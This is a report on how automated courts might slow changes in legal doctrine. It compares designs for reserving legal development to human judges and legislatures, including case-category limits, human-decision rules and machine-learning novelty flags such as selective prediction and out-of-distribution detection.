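# Reserving Changes in Legal Doctrine for Human Judges and Legislatures When Courts Are Automated

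## How judges change the law, and why automated courts might slow it

An automated court is a court or government agency in which software issues the first ruling on a dispute. Lawyers have speculated about such courts since the 1970s. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) describes how courts in Brazil, China and the United States are now adopting AI. It quotes US Chief Justice John Roberts's prediction that AI will significantly affect judicial work, "particularly at the trial level". The obvious cases to hand over are routine ones, which existing law answers and which give no good reason to change the answer.

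Besides deciding disputes, judges build up and revise doctrine over many cases. Doctrine is the body of rules and principles that comes from their rulings and their readings of statutes. If software takes over the routine cases, someone else has to notice when a rule should change, and someone needs the power to change it. Several proposals would reserve that job for human judges or legislatures. Legal development here means change in doctrine through new rulings, exceptions, overruling or legislation. How much of it each proposal would preserve depends on how doctrine changes now.

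### From a lawsuit to a precedent

A case begins at first instance, in a trial court or tribunal that hears the evidence, decides what happened and applies the law. The losing side can usually appeal to a higher court, which concentrates on whether the first court got the law right. A highest court sits above the appeal courts, and in the United States it hears only a small share of the cases that lawyers bring to it.

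Courts need a way to pick out that small share. Van Detta (2026), in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, describes how New York did this in the 1890s. The state put an intermediate court, the Appellate Division, between its trial courts and its highest court, which is called the Court of Appeals. A question of law could go up to the Court of Appeals if the Appellate Division had reversed the trial court, if the Appellate Division's judges had split, or if the Court of Appeals gave permission. The reasoning was that a reversal or a dissent shows that competent judges disagree on a point, so the top court should settle it.

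Most cases make no law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that the parties usually agree about the law and disagree about the facts. A precedent comes from a case in which the court had to resolve a dispute about the law. In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, the ruling then binds lower courts, even if their judges think it mistaken. Some other legal systems treat past decisions only as good evidence of what the law is, and judges there must base their rulings on legislation or other legal materials.

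Judges have two ways to avoid following a precedent they dislike. The more direct way is to overrule it, which means declaring the earlier decision wrong and ending its binding force. Only some courts can do this, and they generally require more than an ordinary error, for instance that the decision was "plainly" wrong.

Lower courts can also distinguish an earlier case. The judge points to a fact that the earlier case lacked and makes a narrower ruling. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a trustee wrongfully gives away trust property, and a court rules that a recipient who paid nothing must return it. A later recipient also paid nothing, but relied on the gift when she took out a loan. The second court may make an exception and let her keep the property. Its rule must retain every element of the earlier rule, add to them, and still produce the earlier result on the earlier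 facts.

### From mislabelled poison to a Buick

A series of New York cases shows how far such steps can change a rule. In the nineteenth century, a manufacturer who carelessly made a defective product generally owed a duty only to its direct buyer. In 1852 the state's highest court allowed an exception. A seller had put a false label on a poison, and a druggist had bought it and resold it. The druggist's customer won damages from the original seller because mislabelled poison is likely to injure anyone who gets it.

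Judges then had to decide what else the exception covered. They refused to extend it to a circular saw's balance wheel, which had lasted five years before it broke, and to a steam boiler that exploded. In 1882 they extended it to a scaffold that a contractor built for a painter's workmen, and later to a restaurant's coffee urn.

Then a wooden wheel on Donald MacPherson's car crumbled and threw him out. He had bought the car from a dealer, so under the general rule the Buick company owed him nothing. Buick argued that the exception covered only things made to injure or destroy, such as poisons and explosives. Cardozo (1916), writing for the majority in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, replied that the exception already covered a coffee urn, which nobody thinks of as made to injure or destroy. If a product was reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made, and the maker knew that people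 other than the buyer would use it without testing it again, the maker owed those people a duty of care. Cardozo did not overrule the boiler decision but confined it to "its special facts", one of which was that the buyer had tested the boiler. He also left open whether the company that made the wheel would owe the same duty, to be decided when a case raised the question.

Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented. He read the same decisions as a general rule with a few narrow exceptions, and thought the majority had gone further than any of those decisions. His reading was reasonable. A federal court had already held, over a dissent, that a car fell outside the exceptions, though Kentucky's Court of Appeals had decided the other way. If New York's trial courts in 1915 had used a program that applied existing decisions accurately, it could well have reached Bartlett's conclusion, and no audit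 against past rulings would have found an error. MacPherson's claim looks routine unless someone asks whether it still makes sense to treat a bottle of poison and a car differently.

Human courts change the law slowly. More than sixty years passed between the poison case and the Buick case. Van Detta follows the new rule through its first forty years and finds that the Appellate Division hindered it as well as helped it. Norum, in *Changing All the Time* (2023), compares the common law to a sequoia adding rings. An automated court is therefore fairly compared with a system that already changes slowly, and in response to what the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, whom Norum quotes, called experience rather than logic.

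### The lock-in argument

*"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) makes the best-known argument that automation would slow legal change further. Crootof argues that turning rules into code gives them a new kind of permanence.

Programmers who automate a rule have to settle questions that its text leaves open. Crootof cites an experiment in which groups of coders automated the enforcement of a speed limit. The groups told to code the letter of the law issued an average of about 498 tickets, while those told to code its intent issued 1.5 for the same driving. Few people will ever see such a choice once it is in the software, and people seldom campaign against a rule they don't know exists. Budgets, contracts and office habits also come to depend on the program, so replacing it can become as hard as amending a statute. A system trained on past decisions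 will keep reproducing them until someone retrains it. Crootof expects such a system to stay out of date unless the law requires regular retraining and someone pays for it.

Crootof counts tiered systems, where software rules first and a person hears appeals, among those that risk slowing legal change. People keep the power to override the software so that they can correct outliers. But when social attitudes shift, the results that now seem unfair are common, and each looks like the system's normal output. The human judges may also come to trust the program too much, lose the habit of deciding such cases themselves, or accept its way of framing a dispute as the only one.

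These claims are predictions from how institutions and software tend to behave, not measurements, and some are out of date. Crootof thought a generalist AI judge was infeasible without a breakthrough, but an article in Lawfare now reports a top score of nearly 89 percent on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, and a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of fellow professors. The point about recoding is also weaker for a language model than for a program with the rules written into it. A language model can read the current case law each time it rules, so a new precedent can take effect as soon as someone adds it to the material the model reads. The point about people holds up better, because someone still has to produce the new precedent. The model is unlikely to prompt them to do so, particularly as experiments find that language models follow precedent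 closely.

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) expect AI to change what people want from courts. They contrast "equitable justice", in which a judge exercises moral discretion in the individual case, with "codified justice", which favours standard treatment. Codified justice is older than AI, and a Jotwell review of their article gives the US federal sentencing guidelines and the tables for disability benefits as precedents. But AI makes it cheap and gives firms a reason to promote it. As people get used to standardised decisions, they may come to value them more, which makes further automation easier to accept. If that happens, fewer litigants will ask for an exception and fewer judges will feel entitled to grant one, so doctrine could settle without anyone deciding to freeze it. Re and Solow-Niederman treat this drift as a risk that governments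 can influence. One response they consider is dividing the work between humans and machines, though they warn that this has problems of its own.

More change is not always better. Michaels (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Legal Change, and Separation of Powers*, describes the job of US federal judges as a delicate balance between respecting precedent and adapting the law to circumstances that nobody foresaw. He argues that an AI judiciary may not be able to strike that balance. A program would fail to do so if it distinguished precedents freely or if it never distinguished them. Michaels also argues that human judges keep a wider community of people paying attention to the law, but this applies more to supreme courts.

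The extreme case is a thought experiment by Kieffaber (2026), in which a new country's human legislators write the laws and a state-run model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can ask Judge.AI in advance exactly how it would rule. Case law, judges, and lawyers all disappear. Only the legislature could change the law in such a country, and legislators would have to learn of bad results without judges' opinions to read.

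AI Frontiers' *Hyperlaw*, however, ties the pace of legal change to the number of court cases. AI could help lawyers write contracts that foresee more contingencies, which would mean fewer disputes and slower change. It could also make suing cheaper, which would mean more disputes and faster change. On this account, the net effect is uncertain. But more lawsuits would speed up change only if they reached a decision-maker who can change the law, and an automated system might not have one.

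### Volokh's case for accepting the machine

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, doubts that humans need to keep most of this work. He proposes that software compete with, say, ten average human performers, and that a panel of experts grade the results without knowing which are the machine's. If the software does at least as well as the average human, it is good enough. For judges, the test is whether the opinion convinces the panel that the result is right. A program that can write winning briefs for either side could draft the best opinion for each possible outcome and then choose the most convincing. It might start as a judge's assistant, and once judges regularly adopted its drafts, it would make sense to let it decide.

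Volokh applies the same test to appellate judges who develop the law. He notes that most of their cases depend on technical questions and that about half of the US Supreme Court's opinions are unanimous. To avoid stagnation, he suggests that governments could replace AI judges every three years and rerun the contest before a panel that reflects current attitudes. This might track social change better than human judges do, since many human judges keep the values they grew up with. For the most divisive questions, he would allow review by an all-human "Highest Constitutional Council", which would leave the AI about 90 percent of a chief justice's work.

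The software that Volokh asks readers to imagine seemed remote in 2019 but no longer does, so his argument deserves a direct answer. In *Justice Not Found*, Paar (2026) answers that AI and judicial decision-making are structurally incompatible. Volokh himself concedes a narrower weakness. Making law requires predicting a rule's effects, but the panel does this poorly and may find a prediction persuasive only because it shares the panel's mistakes.

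The contest also can't show which cases nobody thought to include, because it grades opinions only in test cases that somebody has chosen. Bartlett's dissent is persuasive, and a panel that saw it alone, in a case classed as settled law, might have approved it without a second look. Replacing the judge every three years would bring change, but that change would come from the evaluators' tastes rather than from a case brought by a man with a broken wheel. Still, Volokh does show that a machine judiciary could change the law. How fast it does so depends on who can alter the machine and how often, so the case for reserving doctrine to people rests partly on who ought to make the law, however skilled the machine is.

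### Six designs and four questions

The simplest way to reserve legal change for people is to limit the kinds of case that machines may decide. A second is a novelty flag, which sends an individual case from the automated court to a person when its legal question appears to be new. Under a third design, the automated court pauses and refers the question of law to a human court, much as national courts in the European Union make preliminary references to the EU's Court of Justice, or US federal courts send certified questions about state law to a state's highest court. The question can also go to the legislature, as it did in revolutionary France under the *référé législatif*. A fourth design lets machines give first rulings but keeps the appeal courts, or only the supreme court, entirely human. Under a fifth, people review the machine's rules at fixed intervals, or a sunset clause ends each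 rule on a set date unless someone renews it.

Four questions apply to every one of these designs:

1. Does anyone notice the new question?
2. Does it reach someone with the power to change the law?
3. Can that person or body cope with the volume?
4. Does the answer change later machine rulings?

A design has to pass all four. If a supreme court adopts a good new rule but nobody adds it to the software, the litigant in that case benefits, but the software keeps applying the old law to everyone who comes after.

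This report compares the designs using a hypothetical automated court that decides 1,000,000 claims a year. Of these, 500 are novel, meaning they raise a legal question that existing law does not answer, or they give good reason to change the answer it gives. The other 999,500 are routine. These numbers are illustrative and come from no real court. The true share of novel cases could be much higher or lower, and surely differs between, say, parking fines and product injuries. People will also disagree about which cases are novel, as Cardozo and Bartlett did.

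If one case in 2,000 is novel, a program that treated every claim as routine would classify 99.95 percent correctly and never send a question to a human. Having people read every file would avoid that, but at ten minutes a file it would take about 167,000 hours a year, the full-time work of roughly a hundred people.

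## Which cases are handed to machines and which are kept for people

The simplest design divides cases in advance by type. A statute or court rule lists what software may decide, and people decide everything else. The division depends on features that can be identified without studying the file: how much money is at stake, what the dispute is about, whether both parties agreed, whether anyone will testify, or whether the law gives the decision-maker discretion.

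Agencies have gone further than courts in automating decisions. German tax offices and broadcasters can issue binding decisions that no official has seen. In courts, software mostly writes drafts for a judge to sign. Ferrari and colleagues describe Chinese courts that use software to find similar cases and draft judgments, and Brazilian courts that are building their own generative systems for core judicial work. US courts have been more cautious, but some are now experimenting. In *Keep humans on the bench* (2026), Kralik, a retired Los Angeles judge, objects to a pilot programme that helps judges write rulings. *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reports that California judges are testing an AI assistant and that litigants won't know whether it is reviewing their case.

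### Decisions that leave no choice

Germany draws a clear line by statute. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, covers administrative acts, which are binding agency decisions in individual cases. Under the wording in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an agency may issue such an act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once a case meets the legal conditions, such as whether to close a restaurant that has broken a hygiene rule. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether a vague condition is met, such as whether an exam answer deserves a pass.

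Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows the regional broadcaster to send households bills for Germany's broadcasting fee without human involvement, but only where no discretion or margin of assessment exists.

The condition screens out cases in which an official would have to weigh something, but not cases in which the rule itself is wrong. The statute charged the broadcasting fee per home, so people with two homes paid twice, and the notices telling them to pay were correct. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that charging the same person twice violated the guarantee of equal treatment. An official and a program applying the statute would both have sent those notices, and the law changed because some of the recipients sued. MacPherson's claim against Buick would also have gone to the machine, since on Bartlett's reading the law required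 a judge to reject it.

German legislators foresaw that automatic processing would miss some facts. A bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, copied section 35a into state law and required agencies using automatic systems to consider any relevant facts the person concerned reports that the system would not pick up. This helps someone in unusual circumstances, but someone whose only objection is that the rule is wrong has no new fact to report.

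The tax code goes further. Its section 155(4) lets tax offices assess a return by machine unless there is reason for an official to handle it. Birner (2023) analyses this provision in *Verwaltungsautomatisierung nach dem Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens*, along with two other German provisions on fully automated decisions, section 35a and a clause in the social code. Taxpayers can supply a reason for an official to handle their return by writing in a free-text field on it. The instructions on the income tax form call for using the field when, among other things, the taxpayer has deliberately relied on a reading of the law that differs from the tax authorities'. Taxpayers can therefore flag a new legal question without the tax office needing software that can recognise one.

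The field works only for people who know they have a question. A taxpayer who never suspects that a rule is open to challenge will leave it blank. Someone who just wants a human to handle the case can write anything in it. The official who reads the entry can't change the law, so a taxpayer with a real legal disagreement still has to object to the assessment and then go to a tax court.

### Small claims and large questions

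The best-known plan to give machines the cases below a set claim value seems never to have existed. In March 2019 Wired reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" to clear a backlog of small claims, and the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the story. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* added that the system would rule on claims of less than €7,000 and that the parties could appeal to a human judge. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the Wired article misleading and denies that the public sector had any such project "or even an ambition". *Robot Judge*, by the Estonian dispute lawyer Kendla, also reports that no AI judges are in use in Estonia.

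The ministry did plan to automate the order-for-payment procedure, in which a creditor asks for a payment order and the debtor can object. About half of Estonia's civil cases go through this procedure, which is handled by one department of one courthouse, and the system already generates the documents. For legal development, this is a better way to choose cases for automation than a €7,000 threshold, because a debtor who objects can have the dispute heard in ordinary proceedings. But debtors with a good legal argument have to realise they have one and respond in time.

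The sum in dispute measures what a case is worth to the parties, so a value limit also limits what each mistake can cost them, but a ruling on a legal question affects everyone in the same position. Suppose 900,000 of the hypothetical court's million claims fall below the limit. If small claims are as likely to be novel as large ones, 450 of the 500 novel cases go to the machine. Small claims are probably novel less often, since many are plain debts and few people pay a lawyer to argue a new point over a small sum. But even if a small claim is only a tenth as likely to be novel as a large one, about 237 of the 500 still go to the machine.

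In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), in the US District Court for the Southern District of California, a customer alleged that Valve's antitrust violations had cost him an estimated $3,266.72 in higher prices on its gaming platform, Steam. An arbitrator ruled against him, and he asked the court to set the award aside, partly on the ground that the arbitrator had allegedly outsourced the decision to AI. Whether arbitrators may outsource decisions this way matters to anyone whose contract contains an arbitration clause.

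The court did not decide the question. Federal courts can hear such a petition only if it raises an issue of federal law itself, or if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The most he had sought in damages was $9,800.16, three times his estimated loss. He argued that legal fees would bring the total above $75,000, but his petition gave no estimate of them, and the court dismissed it. He could still petition in state court, and according to Valve, a Washington state court had by then confirmed the award. The argument about AI was plausible, since Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award for overreliance on AI.

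The antitrust claim would also have fallen below a €7,000 limit if measured by the customer's own loss. But it concerned prices on a large platform, and the arbitrator heard his claim together with similar claims from 22 other people. By his account, the hearing lasted two weeks.

### Consent, subject and paper

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, opened its AI arbitrator for use in November 2025. At launch, the tool took only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents without a hearing, and both parties had to opt in, according to *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

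The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes software that summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities. The parties correct the summaries, and the software then produces an overview of the case, with a timeline and a list of issues, on which they can comment. It next analyses the key issues and drafts an award, but the parties see neither the analysis nor the draft. A human arbitrator reviews and revises this work and issues the award, so the tool is not quite an automated court.

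Take-up has been slow. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's report from May, notes that the tool had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. Requiring consent protects a party who knows that a case raises a new question and wants a person to hear it, but not other people whom the answer would affect. Consent also offers less protection when it is given before a dispute arises. The AAA accepts agreement in advance, so a company could write AI arbitration into its standard terms. The Valve customer's claim went to ordinary arbitration under a similar clause in Steam's subscriber agreement. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the AAA expects the tool to spread to consumer and employment disputes, where one side usually writes the contract.

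The choice of subject has a practical basis. Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025) explains that construction disputes without a hearing are typically small and fairly standardised, with well-developed contract forms, and that the AAA had about 1,400 such cases to train the system on. But a subject looks settled because of its past cases, and a new case may not resemble them. Suppose a builder's design software makes an error that no standard contract covers. The case would still count as a construction dispute, and a system trained on older awards may well treat it like the most similar past case.

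A documents-only rule might even send new legal questions to machines. It screens out cases with conflicting witnesses, where the facts are hard to establish. But precedents come from disputes about the law, and parties who disagree only about the law have little need for witnesses. Appeal courts, which make much of the new law, also work mainly from documents. In arbitration, the rule does limited harm to doctrine because awards are usually confidential and don't bind later courts. It would do more harm in a public court.

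### Who has to make the decision

Some governments instead let software help with any decision but require a person to make it. China's Supreme People's Court adopted this rule in 2022 and said it applies however advanced AI becomes. In Brazil, the National Council of Justice's Resolution 615 of 2025 treats generative AI as an aid and leaves the judge fully responsible for the ruling. It also bans some uses, such as predicting from personality traits whether someone will reoffend. The EU's AI Act classes software that helps courts apply the law to facts as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight, and its preamble states that humans must make the final decision. India may follow, since its Supreme Court issued draft AI regulations in June 2026, which Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* discusses.

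California's *SB 574* (2026), which became law on 30 September, forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The AAA opposed the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. In *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith concluded from an early draft that arbitrations based in California could not use the AAA's tool. The enacted wording probably leaves open whether an arbitrator who edits a machine-written award has delegated part of the decision. An earlier version of the bill would also have required judges to disclose when they had relied on generative AI for a ruling, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

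If judges follow such rules faithfully, a person looks at all 500 novel cases, though possibly only briefly. Courts adopt drafting software to save time, so ten minutes a file may be too much to expect. Even one minute a file would take the hypothetical court about 17,000 hours a year, and in that minute the judge would see a competent draft that applies existing law correctly. The rules are also hard to enforce. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026) reports a decision that judicial immunity, which shields judges from lawsuits over their rulings, covers a US judge accused of relying wholly on AI.

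### Lat, Ehrlich and Paar

Legal writers disagree about whether machines should decide any contested cases. The legal commentator Lat suggests in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* that courts start with minor ones. All parties would have to consent to an AI judge, and the loser could appeal to a human. He gives the example of his own traffic ticket, where the stakes were low and he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot".

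A pilot like this could show whether AI rulings are quick, cheap and acceptable to the people who get them, but it would reveal very little about legal development. If one case in 2,000 is novel, a pilot with 1,000 cases has about a 61 percent chance of containing no novel cases. Lat's example also supports the other side, because he was contesting the ticket mainly as a matter of principle, and people who go to court over a small fine for that reason are among those most likely to raise a new legal point.

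Ehrlich (2026), a California appellate lawyer, argues in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* that AI should be used where established rules settle the answer, and that humans should keep the cases that turn on a clash of values, such as many constitutional disputes. He bases this division on six parts of judicial fairness. He thinks AI does well on five of them (accuracy, fidelity to the law, having no stake in the outcome, emotional discipline and speed) but lacks the sixth, conscience, by which he means the capacity to see that a legally correct result is unacceptable and to look for a way around it.

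Ehrlich recognizes the weakness in this division. A case can seem settled by the rules until the judge finds the answer intolerable. Judges who openly refuse to follow the law in such a case risk discipline. In 1997 Anthony Kline, a California appeal judge, declined in a dissent to follow a precedent of the state's supreme court, and the state's judicial conduct commission began proceedings against him. So judges usually act less openly, by finding an ambiguity in the statute or distinguishing the precedent on its facts. Much of the common law has developed this way, in disputes over goods and injuries that are far from the constitutional cases Ehrlich reserves for humans. Under his division, a machine would have decided MacPherson.

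Ehrlich's remedy is to have lawyers help check AI drafts. One division of the California Court of Appeal, in Riverside, already sends the parties a tentative opinion in every appeal before they argue it. Ehrlich imagines courts doing the same with AI drafts and asking the lawyers what the analysis got wrong. A good lawyer could then argue that the rule itself should change. But people with small claims often have no lawyer, and their cases are the most likely to go to software if courts divide cases by category.

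The claim that AI lacks conscience may also matter less than Ehrlich thinks. A language model can list reasons why a result seems unjust and argue well for an exception without feeling anything. But someone would have to ask it to, and its answer would have no effect unless someone was allowed to act on it.

Paar's claim that AI and judging are structurally incompatible leaves less room for dividing cases between machines and people. On this view, a judge needs social skill to find facts, legal skill to assess them and the ability to justify the result with reasons, and AI falls short on all three in kind as well as degree. A text that reads like an opinion is one only if a judge reasoned their way to it. This is a serious objection to machine rulings in contested cases, including those argued on paper. It has less force against a payment order that the debtor doesn't contest, because such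 an order requires little reasoning. It also doesn't show that human judges would notice more new questions. Bartlett, a human judge, met all of Paar's requirements and would still have left the law as it was.

### In defence of a fixed line

Rules that assign cases by category all let novel cases reach the machines, because none of them measures novelty. Their defenders can reply that assessing novelty case by case takes a lot of work and is uncertain, while a fixed limit is easy to apply, public and hard to manipulate. A clerk can apply a €7,000 limit from the claim form. Everyone can read the limit before filing, and a legislature has to vote on it in the open, unlike the coding choices that worried Crootof.

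The claim about manipulation is partly right, since claimants can ask for slightly more or less than their case is worth, or refuse consent to strengthen their bargaining position. But the Valve case shows that a court can enforce a threshold by demanding figures. A test of whether a legal question is new would give litigants more to argue about. The German free-text field is even easier to exploit, although at worst an official reads a tax return unnecessarily.

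A fixed line also limits the damage. If software decides only parking fines, people continue to develop doctrine on product injuries, employment and housing. How much doctrine this protects depends on where the line is drawn and whether it stays there. The AAA plans to extend its tool to other industries, case types and higher-value claims. Law360 suggests that organisations judge such tools by speed, fees, award quality and challenges after the award. A tool could do well on all of these measures and still miss every new legal question, because a party who doesn't recognise the question won't challenge the award.

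To get better evidence before changing which cases go to software, a legislature could have human judges read a random sample of the cases software has decided, looking only for questions that a person should have answered. If one case in 2,000 were novel, a sample of 10,000 files would contain about five. Reading the sample at ten minutes a file would take about 1,700 hours, roughly one judge's working year. Five cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they would show what kinds of questions were wrongly going to software.

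## How software can flag a case as new

A novelty flag picks out individual cases, unlike limits on claim value or subject, which treat every case in a category alike. Most ways of building a flag come from machine-learning research on how to tell when a model is likely to be wrong. Cases where a model is likely to be wrong overlap only partly with cases that are legally novel. If a case is novel because the law's clear answer ought to change, the model may give the existing answer with high confidence.

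### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. The idea dates from the 1950s. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) applied it to models that use the facts of a case to predict which rights the European Court of Human Rights found violated.

A classifier $f$ reads the facts $x$ and produces an answer $f(x)$. A separate function gives the case a confidence score, often just the probability that the classifier assigns to its top answer. If the score is above the threshold, the selection function $g(x)$ equals 1 and the system answers. Otherwise $g(x)$ equals 0 and a person takes the case. Coverage, $C$, is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk, $R$, is its error rate on those cases:

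$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i) \qquad\qquad R=\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\,g(x_i)}{C}$$

Here $N$ is the number of test cases, $y_i$ is the correct answer in case $i$, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose a system answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 16 wrong. Its coverage is 80 percent and its selective risk is 2 percent. With a higher threshold it might answer only 600 and get 6 wrong, which lowers the risk to 1 percent but leaves another 200 cases for people to decide.

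*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose the threshold. A court can set the risk it will accept and automate as many cases as that allows, or set the share of cases to automate and minimize the risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used the first method on photographs. On a standard test, their system could guarantee a 2 percent error rate with 99.9 percent probability while classifying almost 60 percent of the images.

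For a court, the difficulty is that $y_i$, the "correct" answer in the test data, is whatever courts decided in the past, so a low selective risk means that the system reproduces past decisions well. Before 2018, a model would have upheld Germany's double broadcasting fee with near-total confidence, and the test data would have marked that answer correct. A model trained on rulings from other courts might have been less confident about MacPherson's claim against Buick, because those courts had disagreed about cars. Confidence scores are therefore better at finding unsettled law than settled law that has gone out of date. This problem gets worse as models follow precedent more closely. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model the same cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments and found that the model applied precedent more accurately than the judges did.

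Confidence also becomes less informative as the world changes. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves that raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if the answers in any band of confidence are no more accurate than the answers above it. In Doku's tests, this condition nearly always held when the system was uncertain because it had little data, for example about a new user of a film-rating site. It failed when Doku trained the system on older ratings and tested it on later ones. Confidence based on the number of past ratings then worked no better than abstaining at random, because the many old ratings described tastes that had since changed. Film ratings are very different from law, but a rule supported by hundreds of old decisions could mislead a model in the same way.

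Adjusting a program's confidence scores afterwards, for example by relabelling "95 percent" answers that are right only 85 percent of the time, helps little. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the same cases at the bottom, so a court with time to review 50,000 files would review the same 50,000. Averaging several separately trained networks changes the order, and it helped most in their image tests. However, when they tested models on distorted photographs or on cancer images from a different hospital, the models became "over-confidently wrong". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same problem with satellite images. As conditions moved further from the training data, setting aside the least confident 10 percent of answers stopped improving accuracy, and for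 the most overconfident models it reduced accuracy.

### Looking for unusual cases

Out-of-distribution detection is a more direct attempt to identify new cases. A case is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different population of cases than the one a model was trained or calibrated on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines two common families of detector.

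One uses features, the numbers into which a neural network converts an input before it chooses an answer. A standard score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a case's features lie from the nearest group of training cases:

$$s(x)=-\min_{c}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

In this formula, $e(x)$ stands for the features of the case, $\mu_c$ for the average features of training cases with answer $c$, and $\Sigma$ for how the features vary together. The other family of scores uses confidence. The simplest is the probability of the top answer, $s(x)=\max_c p(c\mid x)$. Whichever score it uses, the system flags a case when the score falls below a threshold.

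Li and colleagues argue that neither score measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. The feature score measures whether the input produces unusual features, and the confidence score measures how uncertain the model's choice among the known answers is. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an airplane a cat with high confidence, because that task doesn't require learning the other features that separate animals from airplanes. In one test, they trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The feature score rated a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Language models had similar problems. One classified pairs of sentences with 96 percent accuracy, but a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar pairs also accepted over 90 percent of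 the pairs from two other collections.

Larger models and more training data reduced these errors slowly and did not remove them. Training on examples of "anything else" helped only when the later surprises resembled the examples. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else" recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice. A court could try this by training a flag on old cases that changed the law. The flag would probably catch new cases that resemble them, such as one where another household product injures someone other than the buyer. It would be less likely to catch a question unlike any that courts have faced.

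Detectors can also miss features that a model has not learned to use. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images. The effect is named after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to see someone in a gorilla suit. For a model that classified skin lesions, which are reddish, the detectors generally detected stray red ink on a photograph better than black ink, although black looks less like a lesion. If legal models behave similarly, a detector might flag an unusual sale contract but miss a fact that earlier product cases never treated as relevant.

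Detection also has mathematical limits. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that detection can't be learned in general when familiar and new inputs overlap, and they advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), however, show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a detector can learn to separate the two if every new input lies at least a fixed distance from every familiar one. Software in a traffic court that had handled only cases with human drivers might therefore flag its first collision between driverless cars as new.

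### Strange facts and new law

Many novel cases have ordinary facts. Every German household with a second home received much the same notice, and nothing distinguished the notice of someone who later sued. A score computed from the facts is the same whenever the facts are the same, so to flag one of those notices, the software would have had to flag them all, including those it had processed routinely for years. Adding the date wouldn't solve this, because the date alone would make every recent case look equally new.

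Conversely, strange facts often raise no new legal question. A claim for unpaid rent on a lighthouse may be unlike anything in the training data, yet the lease settles it. A detector that perfectly identified cases unlike its training data would send the lighthouse case to a person and leave the second-home case to the software.

If the software also read the parties' arguments, a language model could easily spot a brief asking the court to overrule a precedent, without any special score. But like Germany's free-text field for taxpayers, this relies on the party knowing that the rule is open to challenge. A flag is most needed when nobody has raised the point, and the reason to change the law may then lie outside the case file, for example in how people now live or in how other courts have begun to rule.

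### When two answers are plausible

Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible answers instead of one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the method. The court collects $n$ decided cases that the model did not see in training, known as calibration cases. It gives each a score, for example one minus the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome, so that a high score means the model was badly wrong. It then chooses an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as a cut-off, $\hat q$. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off:

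$$\mathcal{C}(x)=\{y : s(x,y)\le \hat q\}$$

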